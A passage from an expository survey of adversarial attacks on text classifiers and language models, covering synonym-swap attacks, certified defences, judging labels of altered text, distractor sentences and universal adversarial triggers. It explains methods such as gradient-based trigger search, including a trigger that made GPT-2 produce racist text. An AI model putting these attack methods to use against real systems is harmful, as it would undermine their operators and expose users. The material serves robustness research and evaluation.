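ROCKET was not always realistic either. Its successful attacks on tweets changed more than 1,000 characters on average, mostly by adding padding, when Twitter's usual limit was 280. Chen and colleagues also attacked only one model, BERT, from 2018. Their more telling result came from testing a defence built for the word substitutions studied in the literature. It restored the correct answer for 85% of the tweets that TextFooler had altered, but for only 13% of those altered by ROCKET, a cruder attack.

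### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which attackers would not have to start from a given image. They could take a photograph, combine several, or generate one with software, as long as the result clearly showed either a bird or a bicycle.

Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, wanted to make the task as easy as possible for defenders, so they would throw out any ambiguous image, such as a bird riding a bicycle. The bird or bicycle had to be real, whole and unobstructed, and fill at least half the picture. At least three judges would look at each image, and all of them had to be sure that it showed one of the two and not the other, and that no other judge would disagree.

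Defenders' models could also abstain. To stop a model from abstaining on everything, Brown and colleagues required it to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images. It could abstain on any number of the attackers' images, but a single confident error would defeat it, and attackers would have the full code and the trained model to help them find one. The first model to remain undefeated for 90 days would win half the prize money.

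Defenders first had to pass a warm-up against three fixed attacks. Two changed pixels, and the third rotated and shifted the image. In September 2018, an ordinary classifier scored 100% on clean images and 1.6% against one of the pixel attacks. By December 2019, an entry from Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato had scored 100% on every test, counting only the 80% of images the model was most confident about. Brown and colleagues then announced on their project page that they were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The announcement is dated April 2020 in a copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

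The full contest seems never to have opened. In December 2025, a software directory still listed the last change to Brown and colleagues' code as September 2020. So the perfect score covers only fixed attacks that the defenders knew in advance. Such a score can mean little. Brown and colleagues had stopped both pixel attacks with a few lines of code that added random noise and hid the confidence scores, without making the classifier any better at recognising birds.

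A text version of the contest would need a question that all careful readers answer the same way for almost any text. Film reviews would be a poor choice, because many are mixed or sarcastic. "The acting is superb and the script is a disgrace" is both positive and negative, just as a photograph can show both a bird and a bicycle. Asking whether a text is a recipe or a weather forecast might work better, with rules to exclude parodies and texts that contain both. The organisers would also have to limit the length, because reading a text to the end takes longer than glancing at a photograph. The question would also have to be too hard for a simple program that looks for a few words, because the contest is supposed to test machine learning. Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles partly for that reason.

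### What defenders lose

Defenders lose the ability to prove that an attack will fail. Suppose an attacker must start from a 20-word review and may keep each word or replace it with one of five synonyms. Six options per word give 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, versions, too many to test one by one. But if the synonyms are good, all the versions share one label, so a defender can try to find a proof, called a certificate, that the model gives every version that label.

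Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, did this by working with ranges instead of individual texts. Imagine a very simple model that gives each word a score and calls a review negative if the total is below zero. In "Not worth the price of a ticket", suppose that "worth" and its substitutes score between −0.9 and −0.3, "price" and its substitutes between −0.6 and −0.1, and "ticket" and its substitutes between −0.2 and 0.1. The other four words stay fixed and add up to −0.4. The highest possible total is then

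−0.3 − 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.7.

This sum is below zero, so the model will classify every version as negative. Each of the three words has six options, so the one sum covers all 216 possible reviews.

A real model passes its numbers through several layers, and the method calculates the lowest and highest possible values at each layer. These ranges tend to become wider than necessary, so the method can fail to certify a review that no substitution would flip. Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by training their models to keep the ranges narrow. The film reviews in their test had a median of 10³¹ possible versions, and one had 10²⁷¹. When an attacker chose the substitutes, their models were 75% accurate, compared with 8% for ordinary models and 35% for models trained on extra altered reviews. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) uses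 the same technique for changes to letters as well as synonyms.

The method works much less well for large models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that with BERT the ranges become too wide to be useful, because they grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Another approach, called randomised smoothing, works with larger models because it treats the model as a black box. In the version that Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, build on, the defender makes many copies of the input, deletes words at random from each, and takes the most common answer. An attacker who changes a few words has little influence, because many of the copies no longer contain them. If the attacker replaces r words, and the defender deletes each word with probability q, then

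p(x′) ≥ p(x) − 1 + qʳ.

Here p(x) is the share of copies of the original that get the correct label, and p(x′) is the same share for the altered text. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) sets out this bound. The term qʳ is the chance that all the replaced words disappear, which leaves exactly what the original would have left. If q is 0.9 and 95% of the original's copies get the correct label, then with five replaced words at least 54% of the altered text's copies still get that label, so it wins the vote. With six, the bound drops to 48%, and with twenty to 7%, so the correct label is no longer guaranteed to win.

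Recent work has extended these guarantees, but they still cover only a limited number of edits. Huang and colleagues adjust the deletion rate to the length of the text. In some tests, this increased the typical number of altered texts the guarantee covers by a factor of up to 10³⁰. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models, but only against changes to a fixed number of tokens in a given input.

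A certificate of this kind also guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, even when an edit should change it. Suppose a model correctly labels "Not worth the price of a ticket" as negative, and the certificate covers every possible one-word change. The model must then label "Well worth the price of a ticket" as negative too, which is wrong. Jia and colleagues mostly avoid this by allowing only similar words as replacements.

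If the attacker may choose all twenty tokens freely from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts. Jia and colleagues dealt with a review that had even more versions, 10²⁷¹, so the problem is not the number of texts but that they no longer share a label. Some are good reviews, some are bad ones, and most are gibberish. Proving that the model gives them all the same answer would only show that it ignores its input. The defender would have to prove that the model agrees with human judgement on every text, and nobody has a formula for human judgement.

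Defenders can still make attacks harder without proving anything about the model. Gilmer and colleagues point out that defenders have a large advantage if the attacker has to move first, because they can collect the attacks and train on them. A website can also limit queries, ban people who keep trying, and let users report what the filter missed.

### Is it too easy?

One objection to unrestricted attacks is that they are trivial. Any model that makes mistakes on ordinary inputs will eventually make one if somebody keeps feeding it ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* describes a similar problem in a 2021 contest for altered images. The contest was about methods of altering images, so the organisers scored entries for similarity to the original to keep out ready-made pictures from the internet, which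 would often have fooled the models.

Finding one error proves little. BERT was 99.7% accurate on the Enron emails, so someone sending it ordinary emails could expect a mistake about once in 330 tries. Some of those mistakes would be legitimate messages marked as spam, which don't help a spammer, and even a spam email that got through would advertise somebody else's product. It is therefore harder to succeed by guessing when the input has to serve the attacker's purpose.

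An attack can also be easy and still be a threat, because the owner of a security system would want to know if it were easy to fool. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that people had posted online after fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. These people presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning. One picture showed a dachshund in a hot dog costume, and others showed ordinary objects.

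Some defences make errors easier to find by guessing. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* describes one that guards against word substitutions but lowers accuracy on ordinary text from 96% to 82%. An attacker who tries ordinary texts at random would need about 25 tries on average to find an error in the original model, and between five and six with the defence in place. Gilmer and colleagues argue that a defence that causes more errors on ordinary inputs should count as making the system less secure, unless its designers can show otherwise.

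The paper includes a partial dissent from Goodfellow, one of its authors. He thinks the number of possible errors usually matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against other models. A model might have very few errors, all of them easy to find. Designers should therefore estimate how often they will face an attacker. In one comparison of image classifiers, a hardened model was a better choice than an ordinary one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

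It is therefore useful to measure how many tries and how much skill an attacker needs to find an error, and whether the attacker can reuse the result. The contest rules would have made errors hard to find. They allowed only clear images and let models abstain, and the best entries made no errors on ordinary pictures within the 80% they had to answer, so trying more ordinary pictures would probably have been a slow way to win. But a low error rate doesn't guarantee that errors are hard to find. Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier work on an artificial dataset in which an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs.

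### Why small edits are still worth studying

An attacker who may write anything can also make small edits, so a model that fails on small edits will fail against this attacker too. Small edits also take much less work to test, because researchers can usually reuse the original labels. Real attackers use them as well. Gilmer and colleagues praise earlier work on a spam filter designed to cope with deliberately misspelled words, because spammers were misspelling words that way at the time. Some attackers also have to start from a given text, like the person reposting the leaked chapter.

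Small edits are also useful outside security. Chen and colleagues think well-made synonym attacks are valuable for testing models on unfamiliar wording, explaining their decisions and improving their training. Gilmer and colleagues think errors that an attacker finds are still errors, and worth fixing if possible.

Resistance to small edits is weak evidence of security against other attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the distance limit as a toy problem, hoping that whatever solved it would also work elsewhere. Gilmer and colleagues tested that hope on the best-defended classifier of handwritten digits at the time. Nobody had fooled it while keeping the change to each pixel within the limit it was designed for, although changes that were small by other measures could already fool it. Gilmer's group could fool it every time by altering only the background, which left the digit perfectly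 readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model.

They suggest testing a defence on whole families of harmless changes that its designers did not use in training. For example, a text filter trained on misspellings might face paraphrases or added sentences. They doubt that this would be enough against an intelligent attacker, but they consider it a more reliable guide than searching for the worst small change, because researchers had already broken 18 defences that passed tests of that kind.

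## How is the right answer known once the input has changed?

An attack that alters a film review succeeds only if the model's new answer is wrong, so judging the attack requires knowing the right answer for the altered review. Attacks that swap words for synonyms usually assume that the original label still applies. When researchers asked people to read the altered texts, they found that it often did not.

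### Do small edits keep the label?

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested two synonym attacks in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. The first, TextFooler, was described earlier. The second, GeneticAttack, makes many altered versions of a text and keeps changing the most promising ones. Both had high reported success rates and were supposed to preserve meaning and grammar.

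Morris and colleagues showed people the original and altered reviews and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They set 4 as the passing score, but reviews altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28 and those altered by GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked only how "similar" two texts were, and the researchers suspected that people call sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. A grammar checker also found new errors in 38% of the altered texts (50% for TextFooler and 32% for GeneticAttack).

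In one case, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its answer from positive to negative, which is arguably the right answer for the new text.

TextFooler checks similarity, but its original limits were too loose. Morris and colleagues raised the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9, and the minimum for the whole text to 0.98. They also rejected any edit that added a grammatical error. With these changes, people rated the altered reviews about 4 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets, a drop of 71 to 88 percentage points.

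Some of the lost successes may have been valid. A strict limit also rejects good substitutes that the similarity program scores too low. And an edit can damage the meaning of a review without changing whether it is positive or negative.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested whether readers give altered texts their original label. They ran nine word-substitution attacks on film and business reviews of up to 50 words, and 378 people read a mixture of altered and unaltered texts. Readers gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. About 28% of the altered texts therefore got a different label, but readers also disagreed with the dataset on about 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

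TextFooler's texts kept their label 85.9% of the time, which is not significantly different from the rate for unaltered texts. BAE and CLARE, which use a language model to find words that fit in a gap, kept the label only 55.4% of the time, probably because "good" fits almost anywhere that "bad" does. The rate was 71.1% for BERT-Attack, which works in a similar way and had removed the abuse from most of the toxic comments in the study by Chen and colleagues.

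The readers also suspected computer alteration in 60.33% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.43% of the others. Changing more words made a text look more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether its label stayed the same.

A third study looked at toxic comments instead of reviews. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025), in *TaeBench*, ran 25 versions of existing attacks, including some that edit letters, and collected 936,742 altered comments that had got past a toxicity detector. They then removed duplicates, bad grammar, unnatural text and comments that no longer seemed toxic:

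| Stage | Comments left | Share that people judged toxic | Share that people judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 88.53% | 79.63% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.78% | 81.63% |
| Bad grammar removed | 425,048 | 88.71% | 80.90% |
| Unnatural text removed | 401,782 | 87.97% | 85.25% |
| Non-toxic text removed | 264,672 | 94.17% | 85.99% |

The percentages come from samples of 200 comments per stage, so each could be off by several points. Even so, checking for grammar and naturalness clearly did little to remove comments with the wrong label, since a harmless comment can also be fluent.

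### An edit's size and its effect on the label

These results suggest judging an edit's effect on the label separately from its size. One attack in the TaeBench collection changed "We have incompetent idiots running Seattle and this state!" to "We have capable geeks running Seattle and this state!" The attack replaced only two words, but it removed the insult, so a detector that lets the new version through is correct.

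Large edits can leave the label unchanged. Morris and colleagues mangle the first line of a Shakespeare sonnet into "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" Many characters have changed, but a reader can still recover the line.

Even an edit that preserves the meaning of a text can change the correct answer, depending on the model's task. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change which label is correct.

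### Four ways to find the right answer

Researchers can restrict the attack with a rule meant to keep the label correct. For example, an attacker who adds a sentence to a passage can avoid anything that conflicts with the original answer. Such rules are easy to apply to thousands of texts, but they limit the attack to the changes they cover, and they can ensure a change in meaning without ensuring a change in label. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, needed texts whose meaning had definitely changed, so he replaced at least three words in each with their opposites. One review said a film "may please those who love" loud pop songs but would disgust young science fiction fans. The program changed this to "may displease those who hate" them, and made the fans old. The meaning changed, but the review is still negative.

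Asking people to label the new text works for any kind of rewriting, but the result depends on how researchers ask. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, argue that whether the original label still applies is inherently a human decision. They showed people only the altered review when asking about its sentiment, so the original could not influence the answer, and let them reply that they could not tell. They also mixed in questions with known answers and dropped anyone who got too many wrong. For TaeBench, three people read each sampled comment, and a fourth settled any disagreement. Redwood Research also relied on human labels for its injury classifier.

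Human labels are not perfect either. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people gave unaltered restaurant and business reviews the expected label only 86% of the time, so a test needs a sample of unaltered texts for comparison. Some of the other reviews were probably mixed or unclear, so the test also needs a way to set aside texts with no clear answer.

A program can judge far more texts than people can. *LBA* (2026), which presents a synonym attack that needs few queries, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether altered texts have kept their meaning. Automatic judges are also common when one language model writes attacks on another, because there are too many outputs for people to read. But the judge can be wrong too. GPT-4o's labels differed from the dataset's for 8.5% of the unaltered film reviews.

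Morris points out that when a similarity program checks whether an attack has preserved meaning, it can be unclear which model has failed. His example uses a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Given that two bearded men sit side by side, the model correctly accepts "Two men are sitting down." An attack changes this to "Two women are standing down," and the model correctly classifies the new pair as a contradiction. But the similarity program gives the two versions a score of 0.93, high enough to pass as a paraphrase, so the attack would count as a success even though the model was right both times. Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example, because the error is in the program checking the attack.

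Morris also attacked two similarity programs, using the opposites described above. At any given similarity limit, ordinary attacks on classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as these attacks. He takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples expose real errors by the target. The evidence is indirect because he counted how often each kind of attack worked, not how many of the successful ordinary attacks were invalid.

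The last option is to choose a task whose answers a program can calculate or check. If an attack changes a number in a simple arithmetic problem, the program that made the change can calculate the new answer. If the task is to write code, test cases can check what the model wrote. This allows much larger changes to the input without a human judge, but it doesn't work for classifying film reviews or toxic comments. Even in mathematics, a careless rewording can leave out a condition, so that the calculated answer no longer fits the reworded problem.

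### How a few wrong labels become most of the results

Even when a judge is nearly always right, most of the failures reported using its labels can be false. Suppose an attacker generates 10,000 new reviews, and the model labels each one as positive or negative, getting 50 wrong. A judge labels the same reviews and gets 2% wrong at random. The attacker reports a failure whenever the model and the judge disagree.

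Of the 50 reviews that the model got wrong, the judge labels 49 correctly, so the attacker reports those as failures. The judge mislabels 2% of the other 9,950, which adds 199 reviews that the model had labelled correctly. About 80% of the 248 reported failures are therefore the judge's mistakes.

The list of reported failures becomes much more accurate if the attacker requires two judges to disagree with the model and the judges make their mistakes independently. Both judges correctly label 48 of the 50 reviews the model got wrong (50 × 0.98 × 0.98), and both mislabel only 4 of the other 9,950 (9,950 × 0.02 × 0.02). The list then contains 52 reported failures, of which 4 are spurious.

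The problem gets worse as the model gets better:

| Reviews the model gets wrong, out of 10,000 | Failures reported with one judge | Share that are spurious | Failures reported with two independent judges | Share that are spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,120 | 8% | 1,924 | 0.2% |
| 500 | 680 | 28% | 484 | 0.8% |
| 50 | 248 | 80% | 52 | 8% |
| 5 | 205 | 98% | 9 | 45% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because it depends mainly on the judge, but the number of real errors does change. With a very good model and a single judge, the list mostly measures the judge's quality.

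The judge still labels about 98% of the 10,000 reviews correctly, but the attacker keeps only those where the judge and the model disagree, which concentrates the judge's mistakes in the reviews that remain. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges of jailbreaks with 6,642 human labels. It found that the judges' errors inflated reported success rates, and that attacks that try many candidates accumulate false alarms.

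A search that learns from the model's responses can make this even worse. In the example, the judge's mistakes were random. But a reused label is wrong whenever an edit really changes the sentiment, and changing the sentiment is an easy way to change the model's answer. An attack that keeps whichever edits lower the model's confidence in the old label will therefore tend to favour edits that make that label wrong. Xu and colleagues say such attacks "cheat". They ran the three best of the six attacks they tested at a strength that lowered a classifier's accuracy from about 97% to the mid-70s. The altered reviews kept their original sentiment 69% of the time with TextFooler, and 57% and 33% of the time with the other two attacks.

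In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) measured this effect by comparing successful attacks with failed ones. They asked 43 crowd workers to edit film reviews one word at a time, keeping the meaning and grammar intact, while watching how the model's answer changed. They also ran several automatic attacks on the same reviews. Other people then rated the sentiment of the edited reviews.

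| Who or what edited the review | Sentiment kept when the model's answer changed | Sentiment kept when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 58% | 90% |
| GeneticAttack | 86% | 98% |
| BAE | 82% | 97% |

In each row, the reviews that appeared to fool the model were much more likely to have changed their sentiment. A researcher who checked a random sample of all the edited reviews would therefore underestimate how often those reviews had changed sentiment. Checking the reviews that appeared to fool the model is better and takes less work. In the earlier example, a person would have to read only 248 reviews instead of 10,000.

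### When judges make the same mistakes

The second judge in the example was so useful because it made its mistakes independently of the first. But real judges may both misread the same sarcastic review. Language models are especially likely to share mistakes because they learn from similar text in similar ways.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their mistakes had been independent, this would have happened less than once. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was 72.0%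 accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Kohli estimates how many independent votes the panel is worth with the formula

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Here k is the number of judges, and φ is the average correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise this above about 2.6.

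These items were harder than most. Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be reasonable minority readings. But a search for failures also tends to turn up borderline texts.

Correlation changes the film review example a great deal. If each judge is wrong with probability e, the chance that both are wrong about the same review is

e² + φe(1 − e).

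With e at 2% and no correlation, the chance that both judges are wrong is 0.04%. With Kohli's correlation of 0.391, it is 0.81%. The two judges would then report about 129 failures, of which 80 would be spurious, compared with 4 if their errors were uncorrelated. Judges that are 98% accurate might be less correlated than Kohli's, but even a correlation of 0.05 would produce about 14 spurious failures.

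The TaeBench filter used two automatic judges in this way. It kept a comment only if both a small language model, Mistral-7B, and a specially trained toxicity classifier labelled it toxic. Mistral-7B was 76% accurate in the researchers' tests, and the classifier did much better. The filter removed about 137,000 comments. By a rough estimate from the human samples taken before and after this step, only about 33,000 of those were non-toxic, and the other 104,000 or so were valid attacks. By the same estimate, roughly a third of the non-toxic comments passed both judges. The judges may have made the same mistakes, or each may have been worse at recognising harmless comments than its overall score suggests.

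Requiring agreement therefore also discards valid attacks. In the film review example, two very accurate judges lose only 2 of the 50 real errors, but a weak judge can reject many valid attacks. Losing them may be acceptable for someone who wants a clean dataset, but requiring agreement is a poor way to estimate how often a model fails.

A judge can also share mistakes with the model under attack. If both misread a sarcastic review in the same way, they agree, and the attacker never reports the error. Using a model closely related to the target as the judge could therefore make the target look safer than it is. This is another reason a person is a better second judge than another language model, even if the person makes just as many mistakes.

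### Asking people to settle disagreements between models

Another approach is to search for inputs on which two models disagree. At least one of them must be wrong, so the search can find errors without a known right answer. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) did this with nine models that estimate how likely a sentence is to occur. The models ranged from simple counts of word pairs to BERT and GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model.

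The researchers looked for what they call controversial sentence pairs, where one model assigns a higher probability to the first sentence and another model assigns a higher probability to the second. They found some pairs in existing text and made others by starting from a real eight-word sentence. A program replaced one word at a time, choosing the word that made the sentence least likely under one model while keeping it at least as likely as the original under the other. It then started again from the same original sentence with the models' roles reversed.

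For example, it started with "Luke has a ton of experience with winning". Lowering GPT-2's score produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which another model, ELECTRA, still accepted. Lowering ELECTRA's score produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling", which GPT-2 scored slightly higher than the original.

People saw the sentences only after the search had finished. The study had 100 participants, and ten of them judged each pair, choosing the sentence they would be more likely to come across in speech or writing. The nine models predicted these choices about equally well for randomly chosen pairs of real sentences. On the artificial controversial pairs, GPT-2 did best and the three weakest models did worse than chance. But GPT-2 also failed on some pairs. It rated "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" as more likely than "You can reach his stories on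 an instant", while all ten people chose the second.

The researchers also asked people to compare the artificial sentences with the real ones they came from. For all nine models, people usually preferred the real sentence, even when the model had rated the artificial one at least as likely.

This design largely avoids the problem with the 248 reported failures. In the film review example, only 1 review in 200 contained a real error, so the judge's mistakes outnumbered the real errors. In a controversial pair, one of the two models is always wrong if the question has a right answer. A judge that is wrong 2% of the time would blame the wrong model in about 2 of every 100 pairs. The search also doesn't rely on an original label, so changing the right answer gives it no advantage.

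Some pairs have no clear answer. At least nine of the ten people agreed on 60% of the pairs in which both sentences were artificial, but on only 37% of the controversial pairs of real sentences. Choosing between two odd sentences is harder than deciding whether a review is negative. Golan and colleagues suggest using the same method on models that classify sentiment or answer questions. The search would have to produce well-formed reviews or questions, and their program often failed to produce well-formed sentences of even eight words.

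The method also can't find mistakes that both models make, because the models agree. Finding those mistakes still requires a person, a rule or a calculation that supplies the right answer independently of the models.

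## What happens when misleading text is added to an input?

An attacker can add text without changing any of the original words. If the added text is irrelevant to the question, the correct answer stays the same. Jia and Liang (2017) used this idea in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* against programs that answer questions about a passage. Later researchers have used it against film review classifiers and models that solve math problems.

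### Why not paraphrase?

Jia and Liang used SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer to each question is a phrase in the paragraph. The best system at the time scored 84.7% and people scored 91.2%, but Jia and Liang doubted that the systems understood what they read. A system could answer many questions by looking for a phrase of the right type near words from the question.

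They considered paraphrasing the text, which is the closest equivalent to adding faint noise to an image. But most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so it is hard to build a program that paraphrases reliably. They instead used edits that deliberately change the meaning.

One of their examples is a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla. His uncles raised money for him to leave for Prague in January 1880, and the question asks which city he moved to that year. An attacker could add either of these sentences to the paragraph:

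- "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880."
- "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."

The sentence about Tesla contradicts the paragraph, so "Chicago" would be an understandable answer. The sentence about Tadakatsu is about a different person and year, so the answer is still Prague. A model that says "Chicago" in both cases has treated two different claims as the same. Jia and Liang call this overstability. Typos and synonyms test for the opposite fault, oversensitivity.

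The term can be confusing because the sentence about Tadakatsu changes the model's answer from Prague to Chicago. But the model's treatment of that sentence stays the same. The model still counts it as an answer, even though the changed name and year should rule it out.

### AddSent and AddAny

Jia and Liang's main attack, AddSent, adds a sentence that looks like an answer to the question but doesn't answer it. Their example question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

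1. **Change the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. **Choose a fake answer.** The program works out what type of phrase the real answer is and looks up a ready-made fake of that type. There are 26 types, and the fake answer here is "Central Park".
3. **Make a statement.** About 50 grammatical rules combine the new question with the fake answer: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
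4. **Correct it.** Five crowd workers each fix the sentence, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the real answer.

The attack adds each surviving version to the end of the paragraph in turn and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer. A weaker variant, AddOneSent, picks a version at random, so the attacker doesn't need access to the model.

The other attack, AddAny, adds ten words that don't have to form a sentence. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word from the question, and keeps whichever lowers the model's expected score the most. It repeats this for up to six passes, stopping early if the model's answer is completely wrong. The search can take thousands of queries per question and, like the synonym attack described earlier,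 needs the model's confidence scores. The result is usually gibberish that contains many of the question's words. A variant called AddCommon uses only common words.

Jia and Liang tested the attacks on 1,000 questions. They measured F1, a score that gives partial credit when the model's answer shares some words with the correct one.

| Text added to the paragraph | Average F1, four main models | Average F1, all sixteen models | Human F1 |
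|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | not tested | not tested |
| AddAny | 6.7 | not tested | not tested |

Twelve of the sixteen models were not used to develop the attacks, and AddSent worked on all twelve. The AddAny sequences were more specific to the model they targeted. A sequence that cut one model's score to 7.6 left the other three with scores between 54 and 61.

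People also did worse with AddSent, by 13.1 points, mostly because the attack counts the worst result from up to five versions of each paragraph, which gave them up to five chances to make an ordinary slip. With one random version, they lost only 3.4 points. When people answered wrongly under AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the models.

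Jia and Liang read 100 of the cases in which AddSent had fooled one of the models. The added sentence could be taken as an answer in only one of them, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". They found no such cases among 100 in which AddAny had fooled a model. Word-swapping attacks did much worse when people checked them.

The cases where the models resisted the attack suggest that they had been matching words between the question and the text. They resisted more often when the question repeated a run of words from the original paragraph. They also resisted more often when the question was short, because changing one word of a short question leaves the added sentence with few words in common with it.

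### Retraining against AddSent

Jia and Liang then tested whether training on altered paragraphs would make a model more resistant to the attack. They ran the first three steps of AddSent on the whole training set, leaving out the crowd workers because of the cost. They then trained one of the models from scratch on both the original and altered paragraphs. Its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on ordinary paragraphs fell by less than a point.

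The improvement almost disappeared against a modified attack that used different fake answers and put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. The retrained model scored 39.2 against this version, and a model without the extra training scored 34.3. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers, which helps little against an attacker who can change the sentence's position and the fake answers.

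### Is this a small change or a large one?

The added text can be short relative to the input. The sentence about Tadakatsu adds nine words to a 69-word paragraph, a smaller share than the synonym attack described earlier replaced in short film reviews.

The change in meaning is larger. The new paragraph makes a claim about a man the original never mentioned, so it isn't a paraphrase, and an attacker who had to preserve meaning could not use it. An attacker who adds text can pick any topic and add as much as the model will accept. Some of the tests described below attach a whole document to a short question.

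The attacker still has less freedom than someone who writes an input from scratch, because the original text has to stay and the addition must not change the right answer.

### Triggers that work on many inputs

AddSent needs a new sentence for every question. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a single sequence of words that would cause errors when added to almost any input. Once someone has found such a trigger, people who know nothing about machine learning can use it.

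The search looks for the trigger t that makes this average as small as possible:

average over inputs x of L(ỹ, f(t; x)).

Here (t; x) is the trigger followed by the input, f is the model, and ỹ is the wrong label the attacker wants. L is the loss, which gets smaller as the model assigns a higher probability to ỹ.

To make the model classify positive reviews as negative, the program might start by putting "the the the" in front of each review in a batch of positive ones. It then has to find the replacement word that would lower the loss most. Trying every word in the vocabulary would mean running the model on the whole batch tens of thousands of times for each position.

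Wallace and colleagues use the gradient to avoid this. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient g shows how the loss changes as those numbers change. Replacing the current word, with list e, by another word, with list e′, changes the loss by roughly

(e′ − e) · g.

The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. Suppose each list has only two numbers and g is (2, −1). If a new word's first number is 1 lower than the current word's and its second is 3 higher, the estimated change is (−1 × 2) + (3 × −1) = −5, so the word looks promising. A computer can do this sum quickly for the entire vocabulary. The estimate is rough because it assumes the gradient stays the same between the current word and the new one. The program therefore runs the model on the best few candidates to see which really helps, and repeats the process until the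 trigger stops improving.

Adding three nonsensical words found in this way cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word reduced it to 46%, and ten words to 13%.

The largest drop in accuracy came on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neither. Wallace and colleagues added one word to the start of the second sentence. Three models correctly labeled an average of 89.94% of the entailment pairs without the added word, but only 0.55% with the word "championship". Four other words, including "nobody", also brought the average below 1%. On contradiction pairs, the attack lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points.

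The search used the gradients of only two of these models, but the triggers also transferred to the third, which lost slightly more accuracy on entailment pairs than the other two. All three had learned from the same data, which probably explains much of the transfer. In SNLI, "nobody" is strongly associated with contradictions. Wallace and colleagues found other words of this kind by counting rather than searching, and three of them cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1% and 4%.

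Triggers transferred less well between models that answer questions about a passage. One trigger made the model it was designed for give a chosen wrong answer to 48.3% of "who" questions, but it worked on only 4.2% to 21.9% of those questions with three other models. Another trigger, six tokens long, made the smallest version of GPT-2 write explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples, and it also worked on a version about three times as large.

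### Can a trigger change the right answer?

Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from the triggers they added to film reviews, because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would not be a fair test.

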